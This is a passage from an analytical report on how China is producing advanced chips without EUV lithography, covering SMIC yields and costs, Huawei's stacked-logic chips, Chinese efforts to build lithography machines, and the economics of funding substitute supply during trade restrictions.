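| Yield at 7 nm | Less than a third of TSMC's (2024) | – | Industry sources (Tom's Hardware) |
| Price at 5 and 7 nm | 40–50% above TSMC's (2024) | – | Industry sources (Tom's Hardware) |
| Time from bare wafer to packaged AI chip | About 8 months (2026) | About 3 months at TSMC | Analyst estimate (Tom's Hardware) |
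| Fastest processor core, at about 4.5 watts | Kirin 9030 (2025) | Apple's M1 (2020) is 57% faster | Measured (Ahmad and Wagner) |
| 8-bit calculations per second | 1 quadrillion, Ascend 950DT (2026) | About 2 quadrillion, Nvidia H100 (2022) | Company specifications (Epoch AI) |

A yield figure means little without the size of the chip, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random:

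yield = e^(−defects per unit area × chip area)

Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter chips from the same production line would. At the same defect rate, the yield would be 35 percent at 400 square millimeters and 20 percent at about 620. TrendForce's 20 percent may therefore describe large AI chips from a line that makes phone chips with a good yield. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg also reported a yield of about 20 percent for the largest chips of the Chinese designer Cambricon, which SMIC makes on the older N+2 process.

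Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, relay a higher figure from the Financial Times, which reported that nearly 40 percent of Huawei's 910C AI chips worked in early 2025. A teardown later found that the 910C contained TSMC silicon, which Huawei had obtained through a shell company, so it is unclear how well the figure reflects SMIC's yield.

The price figures are old. A year later, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) gives nearly the same numbers, with a price up to 50 percent higher than TSMC's and a yield one-third as high, but it may just be repeating the earlier claim.

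The long production time delays improvement as well as delivery. If engineers had to wait for packaged chips to see whether a change worked, they could complete one and a half rounds of changes a year, compared with four at TSMC. But they can learn a good deal from earlier tests on the wafer, so the real difference is probably smaller.

SMIC's manufacturing process accounts for only part of the speed gap. The M1 core does 35 percent more work per clock cycle than Huawei's, largely because of its design, and the remaining 16 percent comes from a faster clock. But the effects of design and manufacturing are hard to separate fully, because a denser process gives designers more transistors to work with.

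### Cost per unit of compute

Compute is the calculating capacity available for training and running AI models. Its cost is the price of a wafer divided by the computing capacity that the wafer produces:

cost per unit of compute = wafer price ÷ (chips per wafer × yield × speed of each chip)

Suppose two fabs make the same 400-square-millimeter AI chip, one with EUV and one without. The wafer prices and yields below are illustrative but consistent with the estimates above.

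| | With EUV | Without EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Chips per wafer | 140 | 140 |
| Yield | 80% | 35% |
| Working chips | 112 | 49 |
| Cost per working chip | $89 | $306 |
| Relative speed | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cost per unit of compute | $89 | $383 |

Compute costs 4.3 times as much without EUV. At a yield of 20 percent, it would cost 7.5 times as much.

The cost difference is much smaller for a finished AI accelerator, because the logic chips are only part of its cost. If an accelerator contains two of these chips and $4,000 of memory, packaging and testing, it costs $4,179 with EUV and $4,612 without, or 10 percent more. The version made without EUV is also slower, so a buyer needs five of them, with five sets of memory, to do the work of four made with EUV. For the same amount of work, the difference is therefore 38 percent, most of which comes from the lower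 speed.

Low yield reduces the number of chips more. In the example, each wafer produces only 35 percent as much compute as it would with EUV. SMIC still seems to have enough wafer capacity for Huawei's present plans. Huawei wants to make about 750,000 units of its Ascend 950PR in 2026, each with two logic chips of about 400 square millimeters. At a yield of 35 percent, that takes about 2,600 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, though not all of that capacity is suitable for N+3. For now, memory limits Huawei's production more than logic chips do.

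The gap is wider than 38 percent at real prices, because Nvidia uses a denser process than N6 and has better designs. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 performs about 3.4 times as many calculations per second per dollar. The two chips move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar, so the Huawei chip could be competitive for work that depends mainly on memory speed.

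### Smaller chips and bigger clusters

The quickest way to improve yield is to make smaller chips and join several in one package. Huawei's 910C used two logic chips of about 665 square millimeters each, while the 950 uses two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, this reduction raises the yield from 18 to 35 percent. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* also forecasts that smaller chips and advanced packaging will give Chinese designers workable yields and volumes.

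Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its AI chips between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to raise density by only about 20 percent, so most of the gain would have to come from larger chips or more chips per package. Each added chip makes the package harder to assemble, and a failed package can waste several good chips along with their memory.

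Huawei also links more accelerators together, with 384 in its CloudMatrix 384 system compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Tom's Hardware reports that the Huawei system draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. This approach suits a country with plenty of electricity, but it raises running costs, which aren't included in the price of a chip.

Huawei's next system, due in the last quarter of 2026, is meant to connect 8,192 AI chips. Epoch AI notes that the system's network can't let all of them exchange data at full speed at once. Performance will depend on whether the software can keep most of the traffic between neighboring chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how well this works.

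### Stacked logic

Huawei's most ambitious response is LogicFolding, which spreads a circuit over two layers of silicon and joins them face to face through hybrid bonding. In this process, a fab presses two wafers together and heats them until the copper pads on their surfaces fuse. A signal can then travel a few micrometers to the other layer instead of crossing hundreds of micrometers of wire. Shorter wires use less energy and deliver signals sooner.

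The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched on October 1, 2026. Only the top model of its new phone series has the chip (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged before the launch that the company still faced constraints (AsiaOne, 2026, *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*).

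Tingbo He (2026) reports Huawei's own figures in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*. Density rose from about 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimeter. At the same performance as the previous chip, the main processor core used 41 percent less power and the AI block used 66 percent less.

The density figure includes the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Each layer therefore averages 119 million, less than the 155 million of the flat chip, and Huawei uses about 30 percent more silicon per transistor than before. Stacking makes a chip more compact and efficient, but it doesn't get more transistors out of a wafer. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that an AMD chip due in 2026 would reach 460 million by Huawei's method.

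An independent teardown explains some of the extra silicon. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the lower layer uses the older N+2 process and that vertical connections take up about 8 percent of its usable area. That layer is mostly cache (fast on-chip memory) and input and output circuits, so Downing (2026) asks in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* how much logic Huawei is really stacking. Bùi reports that each major block spans both layers, but in the fastest core, most of the calculating circuits are on top and the caches are underneath. So far, the design looks closer to AMD's stacking of memory with a processor than to a full division of the logic between the layers.

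The power savings also have more than one cause. Huawei lowered the AI block's voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, and because power varies with the square of voltage, this alone would save 58 percent. It could do this because the new block has four large cores instead of one large and two small, so each can run more slowly. A flat chip with room for the same four cores should get much of the benefit. Epoch AI notes that the main core's 41 percent saving applies when it runs below full speed, so a user can't get that saving and the 13 percent higher top speed Huawei advertises at the same time.

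Huawei doesn't plan a folded version of its Ascend AI chip until 2030, and yield is one likely reason. Bonding whole wafers together joins some good chips to bad ones, so the yields of the two layers multiply. If 70 percent of phone chips work, about half of the two-layer stacks do. The figure falls to 12 percent for 400-square-millimeter chips and to between 1 and 2 percent for 800-square-millimeter chips. These estimates don't include bonding failures. Heat may be another reason, since a large AI chip gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip.

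Huawei can at least buy the machines for bonding whole wafers. Epoch AI finds that export controls don't cover them, and techsoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* quotes a Taiwanese professor who also considers them accessible. The main supplier is Austrian, so a new restriction could change this, although Chinese companies have begun making their own.

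### How far the workaround can go

There may be a ceiling on how dense chips can get without EUV, because each generation would cost more and leave less room for error. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimeter with N+4, but this would require quadruple instead of double patterning on at least one more wiring layer. To reach 164 million with a further process, N+5, SMIC would have to move power connections to the back of the wafer, which requires difficult new manufacturing steps. The distance between gates can hardly shrink any further, since even fabs with EUV have stopped at about 48 nm.

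Competitors can use the same techniques. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028 on a 1.6 nm-class process, two years before Huawei's first folded AI chip. Two layers can at most double the density of one, so Huawei would need a third layer or a better process to increase density much further. TrendForce adds that restrictions on equipment and spare parts leave SMIC little room to expand.

The case for continued progress rests on SMIC's record. Between its N+2 and N+3 processes, SMIC reduced both the height of its circuit cells and the spacing between its gates by 9.5 percent, which raised density by about 22 percent in just over two years. Patel and colleagues expect yields to improve as the processes mature, and they argue that the NXT:1980 machines can probably go beyond 7 nm if someone covers the cost. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese chipmaker,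 Hua Hong, at the government's direction, so controls aimed at SMIC alone will matter less. Huawei has already made test chips with bonding connections 1 micrometer apart, down from 1.5 micrometers in the phone now on sale.

Both arguments can be right, because SMIC can keep improving while falling further behind. Its first 7 nm-class chip came four years after TSMC's. Epoch AI expects N+4 to reach AI chips with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Huawei would then have the density of TSMC's N5 eight years after TSMC first offered it, though a phone chip might get there sooner. Subsidies can cover the cost of poor yields and expensive wafers for a long time, but output still depends on DUV machines. Chinese companies were expected to build only about five immersion DUV machines in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with ASML's 130 a year.

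## Building a replacement for the restricted machine

SMIC's workaround depends on DUV machines from ASML, so China is also trying to build its own lithography machines. Building one takes much longer than replacing a material. Korean chipmakers were using replacement hydrogen fluoride within about three months in 2019, and the rare earth market recovered in about two years. Nobody has reported a working chip from a Chinese-built EUV machine, seven years after the Dutch license to export the first EUV machine to China lapsed.

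ASML has no competitor in EUV, so a company that loses access to its machines can't look for another supplier, as it could if it lost its source of an acid. According to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), ASML's EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and the company relies on 5,100 suppliers. The components also have to keep working together. If any of 100 modules can stop a machine and each works 99.9 percent of the time, the machine runs about 90 percent of the time. If each works 99 percent of the time, it runs only 37 percent of the time.

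### Inside an EUV machine

In the light source, laser pulses heat the tin droplets into a plasma at about 200,000°C. Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, makes the source, and the German company Trumpf makes the laser. Producing some EUV light is easier than producing enough of it reliably. In Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, said China's progress would be meaningful once its source was powerful enough, reliable and not too dirty. Stray tin can coat the nearby mirror and dim the light.

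Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine uses curved mirrors instead of lenses. A very good mirror reflects about 70 percent of the light, so about 2 percent is left after 11 reflections. If copied mirrors each reflected 65 percent, less than 1 percent would be left and each exposure would take more than twice as long. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company in which ASML owns 24.9 percent, takes months to make these mirrors and works only with ASML.

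The wafer lies on a moving table called the wafer stage. During an exposure, the wafer and the mask slide in opposite directions under a narrow strip of light. The mask moves four times as fast because the optics shrink its pattern to a quarter of the size. Any vibration blurs the printed pattern, and the stage has to stop, reverse and speed up again after each pass. ASML designs its own stages, and in 2020 it bought Berliner Glas, a German maker of the tables and clamps that hold the wafer.

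The control and measurement systems, which ASML also develops, map the wafer's surface and find marks left by earlier layers. The machine then corrects its aim so that the new layer lines up with the old ones. Engineers call the remaining error overlay. A rival could buy good sensors and still have poor overlay, because engineers tune the corrections with data from machines that have processed huge numbers of wafers.

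Much of this knowledge is in engineers' heads. Former ASML employees built the Chinese prototype, and people close to the project told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. China offered foreign-trained chip experts signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Some recruits worked under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while cameras film their desks, and those who succeed earn a bonus. ASML can restrict who sees its secrets, but European privacy law limits how closely it can track employees after they leave.

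### How long ASML took

ASML needed 18 years to get from a working prototype to commercial chips:

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1997 | An industry consortium begins commercial EUV development |
| 2001 | ASML builds its first working prototype |
| 2006–2008 | ASML ships demonstration machines |
| 2010 | First full prototype, the NXE:3100 |
| 2017 | First machine for high-volume production, the NXE:3400B |
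| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC use EUV for commercial 7 nm chips |
| 2020 | TSMC uses EUV for 5 nm chips |

If China also took 18 years to get from its 2025 prototype to commercial chips, it would have them in 2043. Low and colleagues estimate 2037 to 2039, because they compare the Chinese machine to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which were 12 to 14 years away from 5 nm production. They made a second estimate by adding the 23 years the industry took, from 1997 to 2020, to the start of China's own effort. That gives 2038 if the effort began with an industrial plan in 2015 and 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021.

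The Chinese machine may be further behind than the comparison with 2006 suggests. ASML's demonstration machines had left the factory, while China's was still in the laboratory that built it and contained parts from older ASML machines. But one company's history is a weak basis for any forecast, and a follower may avoid problems that delayed ASML for years.

### Delays a follower can skip

China already knows which design works. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin, so China can start with tin. China can also draw on decades of published EUV research and on secrets stolen from ASML, which Chinese hackers have broken into several times. A team can also buy parts it can't yet make. The builders of the prototype bought components secondhand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer, and used restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. These parts let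 them work on the whole machine while Chinese suppliers develop their own versions, but these sources can't supply a production line.

ASML's suppliers had to wonder for years whether EUV would ever sell. Chinese suppliers know that it works and that the state wants it.

Experiments take about as long for a follower as for a pioneer. Suppose a new set of mirrors takes six months to make and three months to test. Eight rounds of improvement then take six years, regardless of the number of engineers. Several teams could test different designs in parallel, but none could use a round's results before it ended. Low and colleagues think AI could shorten this work by writing software, replacing some experiments with simulations and getting more information from the rest. AI agents have already sped up programming a great deal, so China may catch up soonest in control software.

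A toolmaker also needs years of work with a demanding customer. TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that a TSMC director called them one team. When a wafer comes out badly, engineers have to work out whether the lithography machine or another step caused it, and SMIC has less experience of this than TSMC. Close cooperation may be difficult in China because other companies in the industry are wary of Huawei's growing dominance, according to the journal American Affairs.

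A fab also needs photoresist, not just the machine. Chinese companies have barely begun to develop photoresist for EUV, and even for the older DUV technology their share is below 1 percent. A fab that used a Chinese EUV machine with Japanese photoresist would still be exposed to a restriction on the photoresist.

### The Shenzhen prototype

Nearly everything publicly known about China's EUV machine comes from the December 2025 Reuters investigation. Its sources said that the team in Shenzhen finished the prototype early that year, that it filled almost a whole factory floor, and that it generated EUV light but had made no working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028. People close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

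Later accounts add little. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* stated in August 2026 that the machine had not yet exposed a wafer. This is a stronger claim than that of Reuters' sources, which would still be true if the team had printed test patterns. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) repeated in September that there were no chips, but it cited the original investigation. In October, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was working on its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

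### The light source shown in October 2026

Separately, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, exhibited an EUV light source in October 2026. The company claims that 90 percent of the light source's components are Chinese, but the other 10 percent may include the parts that are hardest to make. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put mass production three to five years away. According to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), that estimate came from staff at the exhibition and was for the light source, not a lithography machine.

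Langdao's product page lists more than 15 watts of EUV light and more than 100 hours of continuous operation, though EconoTimes could not verify that the model on display was the one on the page. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts. A wafer that needs 15 seconds of exposure at 600 watts would need 10 minutes at 15 watts. A hundred hours is about four days, but fabs run their machines around the clock. A weak source can still be useful in inspection equipment, which may be its nearer market.

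Other Chinese teams have reported better figures. One at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method, according to Tom's Hardware. A team under Lin Nan, who used to lead light source technology at ASML, turns 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial source needs about 5.5 percent. Ignoring other losses, a 600-watt source would need a 17.5-kilowatt laser at Lin's efficiency and an 11-kilowatt laser at 5.5 percent.

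### Light, a printed wafer, yield and volume

Headlines about Chinese EUV often treat very different achievements as the same. A machine may make EUV light but be unable to focus it, or it may print wafers but do so too slowly or ruin nearly every chip. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, gave the example of Esol, a South Korean company that has made an EUV source and printed a pattern with it. Ahn said this meant little for commercial chipmaking.

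The dates below are rough estimates for China. They assume that the state keeps paying and that export controls stay in place.

| Milestone | Estimated date | Years after the license lapsed in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light from a complete prototype | Reached in early 2025 | About 6 |
| A printed wafer with some working chips | 2028–2031 | 9–12 |
| Acceptable yield in a commercial fab | 2033–2039 | 14–20 |
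| Volume, with dozens of machines a year | 2035–2043 | 16–24 |

The range for the printed wafer runs from the government's target to a year after the date insiders found realistic, since projects like this tend to slip. Reaching an acceptable yield should take another five to eight years after that. ASML took nine years to go from its first full prototype to commercial chips, and China can save some of that time by copying a proven design. Volume production adds two to four years, because the makers of mirrors, lasers and stages all have to expand. Even ASML, with an established supply chain, needs two years to go from 44 EUV machines in 2025 to a planned 80 or more in 2027. Those figures come from 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview with ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet.

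Many forecasts that seem to conflict are about different milestones. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, and experts interviewed by Jo doubted that it could build a commercially viable one in that time. ASML had machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so all of these forecasts could be right.

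Fouquet said in the interview that China's advanced chip technology was 10 to 15 years behind because it lacked EUV. He gave the same figure in 2024, so it may be a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. *Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that a senior manager at Zeiss put the EUV gap at about 15 years. Both companies know the technology better than almost anyone, but they also want to keep selling to China, and a distant rival makes those sales look less risky. Catching up may also take more or less than 15 years, because a follower can develop the same technology faster than the leader did, but ASML is still improving its machines.

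Other ways of making fine patterns have produced even less. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 meters around, but it remains an academic project. In July 2026, a Shanghai start-up opened a pilot line for transistors made from two-dimensional materials, which are only a few atoms thick. It hopes to match 5 nm chips without EUV by 2029 (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*). Nanoimprint, which stamps a pattern into the resist instead of projecting it, needs no EUV light, but there is no public evidence of AI chips made that way.

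### China's own DUV machines

China is much closer to replacing immersion DUV machines. The news site The Information reported on July 27, 2026, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making them and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A source then told Reuters that the company was Shanghai Aishengna, which had taken in teams from two older lithography firms, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The same source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

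It is less clear whether fabs have the machines yet. The Information expected deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT during 2026. On July 30, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five, which would have been the whole year's planned output. Either the company was well ahead of schedule or planned deliveries were misreported as completed.

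Aishengna's machine reportedly makes 28 nm-class chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. The Financial Times compared an earlier version, which SMIC began testing in 2025, to an ASML model from 2008. Nobody outside the project knows the speed or overlay of Aishengna's machine. An ASML immersion machine can process 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that building a handful of machines is very different from using them to process thousands of wafers with good yield.

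The Chinese machines still depend on foreign parts. Many critical components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output in 2026 to delays among suppliers. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leading design also uses lenses that Zeiss, a German company, sells only to ASML. If those lenses come from old ASML machines, each new Chinese machine uses up an old ASML one, and production can't grow far until China makes its own lenses.

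Output of 20 machines in 2027 would be about 15 percent of the 130 that ASML supplies in a typical year. At 20 machines a year, China would need nine years to build as many DUV machines as the roughly 180 it imported between 2021 and 2024. UBS expects volume production of immersion machines in two to five years, or 2028 to 2031. Low and colleagues forecast that large-scale production of 7 nm chips on Chinese machines, a harder goal, will come between 2032 and 2038. Both forecasts are plausible because a machine good enough for 28 nm chips may still misalign the repeated exposures that a 7 nm chip needs.

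Even a mediocre replacement could become valuable if foreign governments tighten their restrictions. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion machines to SMIC and four other Chinese companies and servicing the ones they already have. Chinese fabs have been preparing for this by repairing older ASML machines with gray-market parts and outside engineers.

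### Why etching and deposition tools advanced faster

Chinese companies have done much better with the machines that etch wafers and deposit thin films on them. Tom's Hardware reports that they supplied more than 40 percent of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025. Their share of lithography equipment was 18 percent, mostly for older chips and packaging. Naura, a Beijing company that makes etching and deposition tools, became the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment by sales.

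Across all types of equipment, the Chinese share of new purchases rose from about 10 to 35 percent in three years. That is roughly 8 percentage points a year, close to the 10 percent that Sprecher and colleagues measured for users replacing rare earth magnets. The Chinese share of machines already in fabs is smaller because it also includes older purchases.

Etching tools are easier to replace than lithography machines, partly because fabs can introduce them gradually. A fab has dozens of etching steps and can try a Chinese machine on an easy one before using it for a harder one. An etching machine also follows a pattern already on the wafer, while a lithography machine has to line up each new layer with those below, which were often printed on a different machine. Etching and deposition had several established suppliers worldwide, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.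 The know-how was therefore less concentrated than in lithography, and no single component was as hard to obtain as a Zeiss mirror.

The pattern of restrictions probably mattered too, because Chinese fabs had little reason to risk wafers on a domestic DUV machine while they could still buy ASML's. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company, built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 and has sold almost none since. But the memory maker YMTC, which got about half its equipment from US suppliers until export controls hit it in 2022, now plans fabs that use mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce. Multi-patterning also helps Chinese toolmakers, because its extra steps need more of the machines they can make.

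Sales of simpler tools pay for work on better ones. Naura's revenue was $4 billion in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times its revenue for all of 2020, and the company has started developing lithography machines. But in March 2026, Naura's head joined SMIC's co-founder and other executives in calling China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

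## Who pays for substitutes when the restriction may end

SMEE found few buyers for its lithography machine while Chinese fabs could still get better ones from ASML. Anyone who builds a substitute during a restriction runs a similar risk. If the restriction ends, the old supplier returns with a cheaper or better product, and the new mine or factory may never earn back its cost. Even if the restriction continues, the new supply lowers the price that made the investment attractive.

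### When a new plant pays

Leaving out interest, a new plant is worth building if:

expected years of high price × margin per ton × tons per year > fixed cost

The margin is the selling price minus the running cost. Suppose a plant costs $100 million, takes three years to build and then makes 1,000 tons a year. Its margin is $30,000 a ton, or $30 million a year, while the restriction lasts, and zero once it ends. To recover the $100 million, the investor needs high prices to last for three years and four months after the plant opens.

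If the restriction has a 20 percent chance of ending each year, it will last five years on average, but there is only a 51 percent chance that it will still be in force when the plant opens. The plant would get an average of about 2.6 years of high prices, worth $77 million, which is too little for anyone to build it.

| Chance each year that the restriction ends | Time to build | Expected years of high price | Expected earnings |
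|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 year | 4.0 | $120 million |
| 20% | 3 years | 2.6 | $77 million |
| 20% | 10 years | 0.5 | $16 million |
| 10% | 3 years | 7.3 | $219 million |
| 10% | 10 years | 3.5 | $105 million |

If the restriction has a 10 percent chance of ending and a plant takes three years to build, several investors might build one. If each new plant lowers the margin by $5,000 a ton, three plants can cover their costs. A fourth would cut the margin to $10,000 a ton, and all four would lose money. Investment would therefore stop while the price was still well above the running cost.

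In practice, the government that imposed a restriction decides when to end it. Lenders know it can do so in the month a rival producer opens.

They also have trouble telling whether a restriction has ended. China suspended its ban on gallium sales to the United States in November 2025, but AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said in its results for that quarter that it had received no permits to ship them to US customers. Hart and Funaiole suggest four possible reasons: a backlog of applications, concern about military use, a wish to favor Chinese makers of gallium devices, and bargaining power over Washington. A backlog might clear in months and a trade deal could remove the bargaining motive immediately, but a policy of favoring Chinese device makers could last for decades.

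### Molycorp and Lynas

Rare earth prices fell for several years after their 2011 peak. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, by Alfaro, Fadinger, Schymik and Virananda, attributes the fall mainly to China relaxing its restrictions, but also to lower demand and a few new foreign producers. China ended its quotas only in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, so their end can't explain the early part of the fall. Before then, redesigned products and the stocks buyers had built up at the peak probably mattered more.

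Molycorp had reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California to sell into this market. The company went bankrupt in 2015, the year China dropped the quotas, and the mine shut. Mountain Pass resumed production in 2018 under a new company, MP Materials, with a Chinese rare earth miner as a minority shareholder.

Lynas opened its Malaysian plant in 2013, after the price spike had ended, but it had $250 million from Japan and survived. Japan wanted a second supplier, so unlike an ordinary lender, it had a reason to keep supporting Lynas even when the investment looked poor. Two companies are too few to prove that Lynas survived because of public money, since they also had different ores, plants and debts.

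### Price floors and guaranteed buyers

Governments can improve each part of the investor's calculation. A price floor protects the margin, a guaranteed buyer protects the volume, and government loans or share purchases leave private investors with less of the fixed cost to recover.

Suppose the government guarantees the plant in the example a margin of $10,000 a ton for its first ten years. The plant earns at least $100 million over that time, so if the restriction ends on opening day, the investor breaks even. The government pays nothing while the restriction keeps prices high, and at most $100 million in total. If the restriction has a 20 percent chance of ending each year, the government should expect to pay about $75 million.

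The US Department of Defense combined these tools in its July 2025 agreement with MP Materials. It promised the company at least $110 per kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare earth material in magnets, for ten years, according to Magnetics Magazine's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public-Private Partnership with the Department of Defense*. The price floor covers material that MP stockpiles as well as what it sells. The Chinese price was then about $63 per kilogram, according to Argus Media. At that price, the government would owe MP $47 million for every 1,000 tons. The government also shares in the gains if the business does well.

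The department also guaranteed that customers would buy every magnet from a new MP factory for ten years. Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy* puts the factory's opening in 2028 and its capacity at about 10,000 tons a year. The government agreed to pay $400 million for preferred stock that it can convert into about 15 percent of the company. The government can also buy more shares at $30.03 each, according to Adamas Intelligence's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Partnership with the US Department of Defense*. The Northern Miner's *MP Materials lands $400M Pentagon deal* reports that two banks committed $1 billion to build the factory and that MP expected another $150 million loan.

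China's April 2025 controls prompted the deal, but they left out neodymium and praseodymium. The price floor therefore protects MP against cheap Chinese metal more than it protects the United States against a shortage of dysprosium or yttrium. The new factory will need dysprosium for magnets that must withstand high temperatures.

Support for gallium and helium is less complete. Hart and Funaiole report that US agencies have put public money into gallium plants at home and abroad. The American company that bought a quarter of Metlen's planned Greek output has also given that project a partial guarantee. The federal financing now available to helium producers reduces their building costs but doesn't guarantee them a price once Qatar's supply returns. Qatar expects its damaged gas units to be back in service in 2029, so a helium plant that took two years to build might have less than a year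 of sales before then.

The United States is also setting up Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile of strategic minerals. Hart and Funaiole warn that large government purchases during a shortage could push prices higher. The money would help new producers more if the government held some of it back until prices fell and those producers needed customers.

### How China guarantees a market

China has invested in its chip industry through a state fund founded in 2014, which raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third phase in 2024. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were also requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

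Such a rule works like a purchase guarantee, except that the chipmakers bear much of the cost. If a domestic machine is slower or lowers the yield, the fab takes the loss instead of the government. A Chinese toolmaker is also safer than Molycorp was, because it would still have customers if the Netherlands let ASML sell freely again. But a company with guaranteed customers has less reason to improve.

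CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that chip buyers have also bought more Chinese chips since the controls of 2022 and 2023, mostly older and simpler types. China's capacity to make those chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half the world total.

### The claim that restrictions backfire

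Critics argue that a restriction makes substitutes more valuable and so creates the competitor it was meant to hold back. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* makes this argument against the US chip controls and adds that they deprive American companies of revenue.

Alfaro and colleagues tested the first part of the argument on China's 2010 rare earth restrictions. They collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths, then used a language model to match the patents to industries and pick out those that help users get by with less of these elements or replace them. They scored each industry's exposure by how much of each element it used and how hard that element is to replace, with dysprosium among the hardest and samarium among the easiest.

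The researchers compared more and less exposed industries within the same region from 2002 to 2018. The two groups had followed similar paths before 2010. After that, an industry outside China that was one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4 percent more of these patents, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, relative to less exposed industries. Chinese industries showed no clear change in either. In one of the patents, the South Korean company Daesung Electric described a position sensor without rare earth magnets and cited the recent price increase as a reason.

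Electric cars and wind turbines were also creating demand for magnet research in these years, but the study adjusts for each industry's total patenting, subsidies and export demand. The surge disappeared after 2015, when the quotas ended, even though electric cars and turbines kept spreading. Inventors, like mine owners, seem to have lost interest once the restriction was over.

In theory, this response requires an elasticity of substitution below 1. Suppose the supply of an input falls by 20 percent relative to other inputs. At an elasticity of 0.5, its relative price rises by 56 percent, so users spend 25 percent more on it, and inventions that reduce its use become more valuable. At an elasticity of 2, the price rises by only 12 percent and spending falls by 11 percent, so inventors do better to work on something else.

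The study estimates elasticities of 0.77 for transport equipment, 0.93 for computers and electronics, and 1.39 for textiles. It infers them from how patenting responded to prices, so they aren't an independent test of the theory.

The researchers also built a model of the world economy in which China uses a tax to triple the export price of rare earths. Other countries lose 0.013 to 0.029 percent of GDP, compared with 0.041 to 0.076 percent if technology can't change. Innovation abroad cuts China's gain by nearly two thirds, from about 0.15 percent to 0.056 percent. When the model instead cuts the world's supply by 20 percent, without a tax, China loses too. It earns less from its rare earths because the price doesn't rise enough to make up for the smaller quantity.

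US chip controls easily meet the condition on substitution, since almost nothing can replace an EUV machine. But in the model, inventors who pay a fixed cost always get their new technology, and they get it immediately. That is a fair approximation for magnet makers who had already finished their research on using less dysprosium, but a poor one for EUV machines, which took ASML 18 years to bring from prototype to commercial chip production.

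### Chinese companies under US controls

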